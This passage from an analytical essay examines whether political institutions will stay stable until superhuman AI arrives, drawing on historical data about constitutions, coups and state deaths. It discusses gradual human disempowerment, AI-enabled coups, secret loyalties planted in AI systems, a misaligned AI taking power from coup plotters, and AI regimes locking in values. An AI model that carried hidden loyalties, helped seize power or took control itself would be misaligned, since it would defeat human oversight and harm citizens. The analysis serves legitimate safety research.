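| Van Rooij and colleagues | Deny for AI that learns from data | Deny for AI that learns from data | Does not arise |

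Only the argument in the last row directly contradicts the date premise, and it is the weakest. Erdil's and Thorstad's objections count against the version of the premise that says "within a few years". Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is compatible even with an early date, and some people who expect an early date agree with them about jobs. For example, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

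AI could become dangerous quickly even if it changed the economy slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the time when AI gains an ability, the time when it affects the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that AI can gain an ability long before it affects the physical world, but much less evidence that the point of no return must come after those effects. A company could lose control of a system, or use it to seize power, while most offices were still learning how to use earlier models.

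## The historical record on how long political structures last

How much a later arrival date weakens the stability premise depends on how long political structures last. Political scientists have counted how often constitutions, regimes, governments and states end, which gives a rough idea of how much change to expect even if AI has no political effect. None of these counts measures exactly what the stability premise requires. Counts of constitutions, for example, include replacements that leave the same people in power and miss large shifts of power under an unchanged constitution.

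### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to identify every constitution that independent states other than the United Kingdom adopted between 1789 and 2006. A document qualifies if it is called a constitution or something equivalent, its text makes it the country's highest law, or it creates or suspends an executive or legislature. A constitution ends when the country replaces it or formally suspends it. Even sweeping amendments don't end it if the country follows the constitution's own amending procedure. South Korea has overhauled its whole system several times by amendment. The US constitution counts as a replacement because its framers ignored the amending procedure in the Articles of Confederation.

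The census contains 792 constitutions. By 2006 countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. About 7% last less than two years, half end by year 18, and 19% reach 50 years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. The 2007 paper also gives a mean of 17 years, which is hard to reconcile with its survival curve. If half of constitutions last more than 18 years and a fifth last more than 50, the mean should be well over 20. The lower figure probably treats constitutions still in force as if they had ended in 2006.

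Whether nineteen years is the mean or the median lifespan of a constitution affects the estimated hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a surviving constitution ends. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of lasting t more years is e^(−ht). If nineteen years is the mean, h = 1/19, or 5.3% a year, and a constitution has a 77% chance of lasting 5 years, a 27% chance of lasting 25, and a 2% chance of lasting the 74 years to 2100. If it is the median, h = (ln 2)/19, or 3.6% a year, and the chances are 83%, 40% and 7%. The median reading fits the data better, since it implies that 16% of constitutions reach fifty years, close to the observed 19%, while the mean reading implies 7%.

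On either reading, a typical constitution will probably still be in force in 2031. It will probably be gone by 2050, the LEAP experts' median forecast for the arrival of AGI, and its survival to 2100 would be a surprise.

A constant rate is a simplification. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk peaks at around ten years and again at around thirty-five, and seems to fall only as a constitution approaches fifty. Some risk remains even then. In 1974 Sweden replaced a constitution that had lasted 165 years. Lifespans also vary widely by region, with a mean of 10.2 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. The average lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since, and newer constitutions remained more fragile after the researchers allowed for other risks.

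Coups and defeat in war raise the risk that a constitution will be replaced, while ease of amendment lowers it. The researchers estimate that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years if it is easy to amend, compared with 13% if it is hard to amend. They argue that a rigid constitution may serve a country well until technology starts to change fast. If so, rapid progress in AI would be hardest on countries with rigid constitutions. The United States looks vulnerable because three-quarters of the states must ratify any amendment. But its courts can reinterpret the text, and in the data that kind of review cuts the risk of replacement by roughly 40%.

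### Regimes

Only about half of new constitutions take effect within three years of a regime transition. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844, the most of any country, under governments that Elkins and colleagues describe as consistently authoritarian. Colombia changed regime several times under a single constitution. Because constitutions and regimes can change independently, two projects try to measure regimes directly.

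Polity, the older dataset, scores each country from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic). According to QoG's *Regime Durability*, a regime's age resets to zero when its score moves three points within three years, or when a period without stable institutions ends. According to Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, Polity's staff re-examine recent scores every year and may revise them, so a regime change can look different in the data a few years later.

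Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, combines the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. It sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that constrain the executive. V-Dem also identifies episodes of change in a country's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. An episode begins when the score moves by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts if such movements add up to more than 0.1.

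Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Democracy Report 2026* and found that 62 of 179 countries were in an episode at the end of 2025. Forty-four were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Ten years earlier, 44 countries were in an episode of either kind. The number of liberal democracies has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31.

The United States is one of the countries no longer classified as liberal democracies, after more than fifty years as one. Nord and colleagues put its level of democracy back where it was in 1965. Their measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, though the electoral measures held steady. The new classification is uncertain, because the United States could still be a liberal democracy within the margin of error, but the decline was unusually large. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year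 drop, five of them after military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, after its president seized extra powers.

This change matters more to AI safety than a similar one almost anywhere else would, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies. The assumption of stable political structures still formally holds, since Congress sits, the courts are open and the constitution is unchanged. But a safety plan that relies on Congress to restrain a president who wants to misuse AI or speed up its development is less dependable than it was in 2024.

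### Coups and the deaths of states

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes plots, rumours, popular uprisings, foreign invasions and self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes unconstitutional powers. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier datasets, checked doubtful cases against news archives, and found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. More than two-thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas, and twelve were in Europe.

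Coups have become rarer since the mid-1960s. The 227 successes average 3.7 a year. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses the same dataset, counts 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024, leaving only about eighteen for 2011 to 2024. That difference is approximate because Powell and Thyne revise the dataset, and their latest entry is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. Still, few coups happen in countries that are developing advanced AI. The likelier danger there is that a leader in office takes more power than the law allows, and the dataset excludes such cases.

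States die less often than governments fall. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now, one died every three years on average. Assuming roughly 65 states existed at a typical moment, each faced a risk of about 0.5% a year. In *How States Die*, Linda Kinstler (2026) reports that Fazal's earlier book counted 66 deaths among 207 states by 2000, most of them violent.

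That rate is too low for much of the world. Griffiths (2025) points out that most statistical studies that go back to the nineteenth century include only about a tenth of the states that existed then. Hundreds of others, mainly in Africa and Asia, disappeared by the early twentieth century as European empires expanded.

Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. No member of the United Nations has disappeared through conquest, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Partial exceptions include North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's brief seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Fazal also counts some American occupations, such as those of Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths, even though the borders did not change.

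Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to establish and enforce. Fazal warned in *State Death* that violent state death might become common again if American power or preferences changed. Its rarity since 1945 is therefore a good guide to the next seventy-four years only if something keeps enforcing the norm. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the most serious test of the norm so far.

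A count of successful coups and conquests would omit the end of the Soviet Union, though few events since 1945 have changed the balance of power more. In August 1991 plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, which Powell and Thyne record as a failed coup. The Soviet Union dissolved four months later without any foreign conquest.

### Correcting for old and wealthy democracies

A risk of 3.6% a year is clearly wrong for a country like the United States. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientist Daniel Treisman found that no democracy had ever failed when its income per person was above $22,000, or after it had lasted 65 years. In his statistical model, the American risk of breakdown peaked at almost 1 in 25 a year in the nineteenth century and has been much lower since. His later paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), calls the present risk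 extremely low. *Why Democracies Survive*, a Journal of Democracy essay covering 1920 to 2019, concludes that affluent democracies are very likely to endure, except perhaps where the wealth comes from oil or minerals.

Skeptonomics' blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* pools the records of all democracies more than fifty years old and finds no cases of backsliding in 1,076 country-years. The risk could still be just under 0.3% a year, based on a standard rule that puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n when an event has not happened in n trials. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but old democracies are few and most of their later years fall in the same calm period after 1945, so the true ceiling is probably higher.

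These reassuring results concern outright breakdown, but the record on slower erosion is different. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* reports that older democracies were almost immune to military coups in the twentieth century, but their age did little to protect them from the recent wave of elected leaders who expand their own power. Income inequality predicted this erosion better than age did, in more than a hundred statistical models. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, caution against generalising from the United States, a democracy that is at once wealthy, old and unequal.

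Rates of erosion look more like the rates for constitutions. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 to 31 in sixteen years, a net loss of 2.3% a year, although starting from the peak in 2009 exaggerates the long-run trend. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America with a mean life of 43 years, which coincidentally also gives a rate of 2.3% a year (1/43).

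The table shows the chance of lasting for three periods, counted from 2026, with each rate held constant.

| Structure | Risk per year | 5 years | 25 years | 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical constitution | 3.6% | 83% | 40% | 7% |
| Constitution in Western Europe or North America | 2.3% | 89% | 56% | 18% |
| State, at the 1816–1945 rate | 0.5% | 98% | 88% | 69% |
| Democracy over fifty years old, at the ceiling for breakdown | 0.3% | 99% | 93% | 80% |

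Every structure in the table has a better than 80% chance of lasting five years, so the choice of rate hardly matters for a five-year forecast. Over 74 years the chances range from 7% to 80%, so anyone who assumes stability until 2100 needs to specify what would count as a break. The assumption is fairly safe if it only requires the United States to avoid dictatorship, but not if it requires American courts and Congress to keep their strength, part of which may already be gone.

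The premise also requires several structures to last at the same time. Suppose it depends on five, each with an 80% chance of surviving to 2100. If they survive or fail independently, the chance that all five survive is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But political breaks cluster, as they did around the two world wars, which makes it more likely both that all five survive and that several fail at once. One of the five would surely be China, where the figures for old democracies don't apply. The Communist Party has governed since 1949, but the survival of one regime is weak evidence of the risk it faces each year.

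### Technologies that helped to reorder politics

These rates average over calm periods and periods in which a new technology was upsetting the old order. Printing is the usual example of such a technology. Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz by the mid-1450s. Martin Luther began his protest against the Catholic Church about sixty years later, in 1517, and printers spread it across Germany faster than the authorities could suppress it. The religious wars that followed lasted, on and off, until 1648, nearly two hundred years after Gutenberg's press. They ended with the Peace of Westphalia, which people often treat as the beginning of the modern system of states. Printing was only one cause among several, since Luther would have failed without princes who had their own reasons to defy the Church.

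Industrialisation changed British politics somewhat faster. James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use in 1776. Manchester became a major industrial city but had no member of Parliament of its own until the Reform Act of 1832, and not all adult men could vote until 1918. Parliament survived by changing who could elect it, much as Elkins and colleagues would expect of a flexible constitution.

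The same technology destroyed other states much more quickly. European powers controlled roughly a tenth of Africa in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914, helped by steamships, railways, machine guns and medicine for malaria. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army killed some ten thousand Sudanese soldiers and lost fewer than fifty, and the Sudanese state ended soon afterwards. Griffiths suggests that the disappearance of states in this era may be the largest in history.

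The difference in speed came mostly from who had the technology. Britain had generations to adjust to its own factories, while Sudan faced the finished weapons in battle. The long delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, as with electricity, are evidence about how a society absorbs a technology it has adopted, but much weaker evidence about what happens when one state or company is far ahead of everyone else.

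Nuclear weapons are a third case, in which a technology may have made the existing order more stable. Fazal lists the start of the nuclear age among the reasons great powers stopped fighting one another for territory after 1945. It can't be the only reason, because governments signed the United Nations Charter, with its ban on conquest, in June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb.

These examples are hand-picked. Nobody cites refrigeration or the sewing machine as a precedent, because no great political break followed them, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how often technology overturns governments. The cases do show that technology can take anywhere from a few decades to two centuries to do so.

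### How governments dealt with AI in 2025 and 2026

So far, governments have dealt with AI through institutions that predate it. The European Union passed an AI Act and then amended it through its usual legislative process. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect in July and postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

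In the United States, even the most radical AI proposal is an ordinary bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in October, under its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices.

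Diplomacy has followed the same pattern. After thirteen years of talks, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed in November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding.

This is evidence that AI at its present level can coexist with existing institutions, but it is only weak evidence against the Foundation for American Innovation's argument that near-term AI will dislodge them, because it covers just two years. A structure with a 5.3% annual risk of breaking has a 90% chance of lasting two years, and one with a 0.3% risk has a 99% chance. Seeing no break is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if institutions are very durable as if they are fragile.

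The record is even weaker evidence about superhuman AI, because no such system has existed during it. A subpoena works because a company needs courts, banks, staff and customers, and has no means of resisting the state. Superhuman AI might change that, or might make the state less dependent on its citizens. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 tested either possibility.

Existing institutions may also survive but act too late. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The first of the EU's postponed duties will not begin until December of that year, when Geneva's experts will still be working on their draft.

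## Theoretical arguments that advanced AI would itself change political structures

Every historical rate of regime change comes from a world in which governments needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If advanced AI removed that need, regimes might fall much more often or much less often than before. Theorists have argued for both, and they also disagree about who would end up with power.

### Gradual disempowerment

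*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their governments without any AI system rebelling. In their account, governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and protest, and partly because governments depend on them. A government with a sick and uneducated population collects less tax and recruits worse soldiers, and if it harms soldiers' families badly enough, the soldiers may mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than voting to make governments serve people, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a state without it.

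The dependence is large. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

AI would gradually reduce people's influence over the economy and government. Once AI does a job better or more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't. Students stop training for work they expect to disappear, which speeds up replacement. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits instead of wages. Automated police and soldiers don't refuse orders, and automated surveillance can detect unrest before it spreads. Officials ask AI to draft laws and then to interpret them, until citizens need AI to know what the law is. This could happen even if each decision is sensible for the person who makes it and every AI system does what its user asks.

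Culture could drift in a similar way. Beliefs that ruined their followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful a widespread belief could be. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves, so an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. A minor early example is Sydney, an unstable persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

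Kulveit and colleagues think that using states, markets and culture to correct one another often just moves the problem. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, it prevents poverty but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. If it censors AI propaganda, it gains control over what people can say. AI companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying for more automation.

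At first, people might lose only relative influence, while the economy boomed and elections went on as usual. Eventually they might struggle to afford land, energy or food. Gradual disempowerment threatens the stability premise mainly during and after the transition, because it requires AI that can replace most workers and officials. The process could still be quite fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040.

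Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could require human oversight and tax AI revenue, and AI delegates could argue for ordinary people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that accept limits may fall behind countries that don't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

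The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Lords needed their serfs and plantation owners needed their slaves, yet they treated them terribly, so being needed is not enough to secure good treatment. People may also be treated well without being needed. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who vote but neither work nor fight. But pensioners are the parents and former colleagues of people the state still needs, and no country has ever consisted almost entirely of pensioners, so history can't show whether votes alone would protect them.

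### The intelligence curse and the oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series published in April 2025, Drago and Laine similarly argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because doing so pays, and will lose that incentive when AI does the work. In the essay on which the series builds, Drago wrote that AGI is more like coal or oil than the plow or the steam engine, because exploiting it takes immense wealth and a few organisations will control it. Drago expected the outcome to become fixed one to five years after AI becomes better, cheaper and more reliable than people at most work.

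The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Political scientists call a country that lives on income from such resources a rentier state. Its ruler needs to collect little tax, so citizens have less leverage to demand a say, and the ruler can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. South Korea and Taiwan had no such income, so their governments had to educate a workforce. Both countries became democracies about two generations later.

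Rentier states are the best evidence for the argument, but its supporters sometimes misdescribe them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That fairly describes many Venezuelans, but Saudi and Omani citizens receive free health care, subsidies and public jobs, though they cannot vote out their rulers. The Gulf states therefore show that a government can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need while giving them very little power.

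Other cases suggest that timing matters. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and remains one. Venezuela had competitive elections for four decades while living on oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries back to the nineteenth century and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries whose profits had mostly gone to foreign companies.

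If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effects of AI depend on who receives its profits. A government that collected most of them could stop depending on its citizens. If AI companies kept them, the government would still need to tax people, or would come to depend on the companies. The shift could begin well before AI accounts for most of the economy. In Chile in 1900, nitrate and iodine made up only 14% of output but supplied half of the government's revenue.

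*Position* recommends that legislatures pass a token tax, a tax on the units of text that AI models process, before governments lose the incentive to care. But the tax would itself make AI a government's main source of income, which is the situation the paper warns about. Directly giving citizens shares in AI companies would avoid some of this problem, if the state kept enforcing their ownership.

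The experience of oil states makes the intelligence curse plausible for countries with weak institutions and is somewhat reassuring for old democracies. That reassurance is limited because oil replaces only taxes. Oil-rich rulers still need people to run the ministries and guard the palace, and AI might replace those people too.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument unconvincing. He argues that wages may disappear, but people will still own capital, and superhuman AI can invest it for them. If that AI is loyal to its owner, even someone who knows nothing about finance need not lose money to a machine. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people.

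Defenders of the thesis reply that formal ownership may not carry much real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over how Parliament spends it. They also point out that living on capital alone is risky, because someone whose savings are stolen may lose everything if they can't earn wages. Ownership also didn't keep earlier elites in power during rapid growth. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

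The comparison with kings is weaker than it sounds, because kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I and Louis XVI fought to keep theirs and were beheaded, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered what had happened to them. If the transfer of power to AI followed that pattern, it would look more like a takeover than a slow drift. The decline of the aristocracy is a closer match for a gradual loss. Commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett noted that few people regret that decline, and argued that peaceful human disempowerment could also be good from an impartial point of view. Even if Barnett is right that the change would be good, that doesn't suggest present institutions would survive it.

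Davidson's objection seems largely right about humanity as a whole, since some people would probably keep control of obedient AI, but it gives much less support to the premise that political structures will stay stable. Davidson says that only a small fraction of people will own significant capital. If their AI systems do nearly all the work, everyone else depends on their goodwill or on the state. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar tail risk, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho also allows for the opposite, a superabundant world with more freedom than people have ever had.

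Lawyers have suggested ways to keep people formally in charge. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", corporations that AI runs and people own, so that courts have someone to hold responsible. The paper responds to the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by arguing that AI will become a large part of the economy with or without them. But it concedes that many of the remedies will have to be political, so A-corps can't replace a working state.

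A more hopeful objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people. A voter could ask an honest assistant whether a bill would weaken elections, and legislators could ask where automation was leading. These warnings would help a good deal with problems that persist because people don't understand them, but less with races, in which each company or country understands the danger and fears falling behind if it stops. AI companies, for example, already build systems whose risks their own leaders describe as serious.

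Advice also depends on whose interests the adviser serves. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, officials may approve recommendations they can't evaluate, and the state may pursue its own survival at the officials' expense. If the AI is loyal to the president instead, a republic has acquired the means to run a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee the problem and adjust the AI's goals. Some surely would, but only if someone still had the authority and expertise to do it.

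### Resistance, and the first tests

The sociological objection to theories of gradual decline is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these theories include only feedback that makes matters worse. Unions, churches, parties and rival elites organise when a technology threatens their interests, which provokes others to organise against them. The history of weapons shows that people shape technology as well as being shaped by it. A model that leaves out conflict will therefore predict a smooth slide into catastrophe, when reversals and sudden breaks are more likely.

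This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and argue that competition would defeat it. A country that bans AI from its ministries may stay responsive to its citizens while richer, more automated rivals overtake it. But they mostly assert this without showing it, and countries have kept costly labour laws and welfare states for generations despite foreign competition.

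Jedlička's objection does not support the assumption of stable politics. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI, whether or not it arrives. The model is a bank run, in which savers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Mass resistance might preserve human control but bring down governments in the process. It could also happen before any superhuman system exists, which would make false even the weaker premise that political structures stay stable until such a system arrives.

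*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to model the process formally. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention push institutions towards visible crises and away from slow, serious problems. Experts in prevention leave, officials delegate more to AI, and the remaining people lose the skill to challenge it. The values built into the AI stay fixed while human values change. In simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with standard ones, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions.

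A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a result depends on its assumptions. Let C be people's capacity to govern, and suppose it starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate k, so that C = e^(−kt). If the point of no return is C = 0.2 and society reaches it after 17.5 years, k is about 9.2% a year. A safeguard that lowers k delays that point but can't prevent it. If people also rebuild a fraction r of the lost capacity each year, however, C settles at r/(r + k) and never falls to 0.2 as long as r is above 2.3%.

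So the endpoint depends on whether people can rebuild even a little, which is close to Jedlička's complaint. Sahoo argues that they can't, because rebuilding would compete for money with crises and with efficient AI systems. That may be true, but the simulation assumes it, so the figures in years are illustrations rather than forecasts. Sahoo's preferred remedies, which act directly on r, include constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a class of decisions that people must make slowly and for themselves.

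Evidence from real AI use is still limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "situational disempowerment", in which an assistant distorts a user's beliefs, supplies the user's value judgments or leads the user to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for disempowerment, though the rate was higher when users discussed relationships and other personal matters. This potential became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations favourably.

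The favourable ratings support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people will choose AI that weakens their influence. However, the study measures single conversations, so it provides little evidence about states. To connect its findings to states, the study suggests that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before fully autonomous AI does. If the people in those teams have stopped exercising judgment, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. Testing that would require studying ministries or companies over several years.

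Some critics also question the theory's starting point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that the theory depends on institutions being well enough aligned with people today for corrective feedback to work, and that a mistake about this affects the rest of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy people to some degree. If that degree is lower than they think, people have less to lose but also weaker tools for stopping the decline.

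### AI-enabled coups

Power could also change hands quickly and on purpose, a danger that Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025). Anyone who seizes a state today needs help from many people, including soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom can refuse. The 1991 coup against Gorbachev collapsed after Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and the legislature voted to end it within hours.

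If a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If it needs only 20 people, the chance is 82%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do, but replacing most of them with obedient machines would still remove a check. Wealth and old institutions may therefore protect democracies less than the coup statistics suggest, because part of that protection comes from people refusing to take part.

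Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, and suggest safeguards for each.

| Risk factor | Main safeguards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders replace officials or soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally | Require government and military AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power | Leaders may control the people who write and interpret the rules |
| Someone inside an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty | Independent audits and strong internal security | Auditors may not find a well-hidden loyalty |
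| A few people have sole access to the most capable AI | Share access and information among several bodies, and buy critical systems from several suppliers | Wider access creates more chances for theft or misuse |

The safeguards take fairly little effort to set up while people still do most of the work, and several resemble existing practice. Armies already teach soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, and banks require two people to approve large transfers. Getting the safeguards adopted is harder, because the people best placed to adopt them are the ones they would restrain. Legislatures and company boards would have to insist on them before the AI is in place.

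The most natural objection is that a group trying to seize power would face rivals with comparable systems. Foreign governments would also have strong reasons to interfere, and some strategists expect them to sabotage any project that came close to giving one country dominance. These are good reasons to doubt that a coup would be easy while several developers have similar capabilities. But if AI sped up research tenfold, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A president who already commands the army would also be in a different position from a company, because domestic rivals would need forces of their own, however good their AI was.

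A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues persuasively that people who stage a coup with AI may not keep the AI under control. They have to trust it with real force and can't rely on many people to watch over it, so a misaligned system could then take the power for itself. This argument counts against treating the danger from ambitious humans as an alternative to the danger from misaligned AI, as people sometimes do. Audits for secret loyalties are useful against both dangers.

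### Hammond's argument that states will become too weak

Samuel Hammond fears weak governments as much as strong ones. Hammond's 2023 series *AI and Leviathan*, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished, opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society would have to give up on privacy, line its buildings with lead, or create an intrusive agency to police the glasses. Hammond thinks AI will present the same choice, because it extracts information that used to be hidden and gives individuals new powers.

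The argument about states rests on private companies adopting AI faster than governments, which have to follow procurement rules and respect constitutional rights. The Foundation for American Innovation essay gives the example of a nearly perfect AI lie detector. American police couldn't force a suspect to take the test, but a private employer could secretly record an interview and run the test on the recording. People who want security, quick dispute resolution or safe products would increasingly buy them from private organisations. Courts would be overwhelmed by AI-written lawsuits, tax inspectors would face AI accountants, and government would shrink even if no one attacked it.

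Hammond's model for this is the taxi industry. In New York, according to the Foundation for American Innovation series, taxis' share of for-hire trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, as apps replaced a public commission's rules with their own ratings and prices. The city adapted late, using the same commission in 2018 to cap the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for their drivers.

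Some of Hammond's historical evidence suggests that new technology can also strengthen governments. Between 1817 and 1905, railways and telegraphs made it easier for politicians in Washington to monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. AI is a monitoring technology too, so it could do the same for governments that manage to use it. A later paper, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), accepts that AI could either strengthen or weaken governments. It uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a state that overpowers society and one too weak to govern it, and AI could push a country out of that corridor in either direction.

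Bullock and colleagues cite discouraging evidence about whether governments can use AI. A machine learning system correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear process for following up. They recommend building such processes now, along with human oversight, technology that protects privacy and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. Hammond's *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024) is more pessimistic. It predicts that an intelligence explosion would probably cause state collapse or regime change even in the best case, and that Congress would have to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

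The prediction about an intelligence explosion is asserted with little argument. The case for gradual weakening is better, and it applies even if superhuman AI is decades away. In Hammond's 2023 account, superintelligence arrives around 2045, after twenty years of weaker AI hollowing out the American state. By then, nobody can stop engineers from switching on the superintelligence. Hammond concludes that the order of events matters, because earlier AI could destroy the institutions people need to handle later AI. If superhuman AI arrives in 2028 instead, weaker AI will have had little time to erode those institutions, and Hammond's argument becomes mostly an argument about the transition.

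### Regimes that could last indefinitely

These changes need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both effective influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people who rely on a system may still be able to change or replace it. Dictatorships have always ended eventually, and people have often regained rights they had lost.

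In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), hosted by Forethought, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make lock-in possible, meaning that a set of values or rulers becomes very hard to displace for a very long time. Regimes have ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, subordinates rebelled or enemies invaded. An institution run by AI could address each cause. It could store its founders' values digitally, along with AI systems able to interpret them in new situations, and copy both exactly. Its officials would not age or develop ambitions of their own. If it were stronger than every rival, nobody could conquer it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

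Error correction is the most technical step. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its values, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If it restores all five to the majority version at each check, a corrupted version replaces the original only when at least three copies are corrupted in the same way between checks, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. Adding more copies reduces the risk further.

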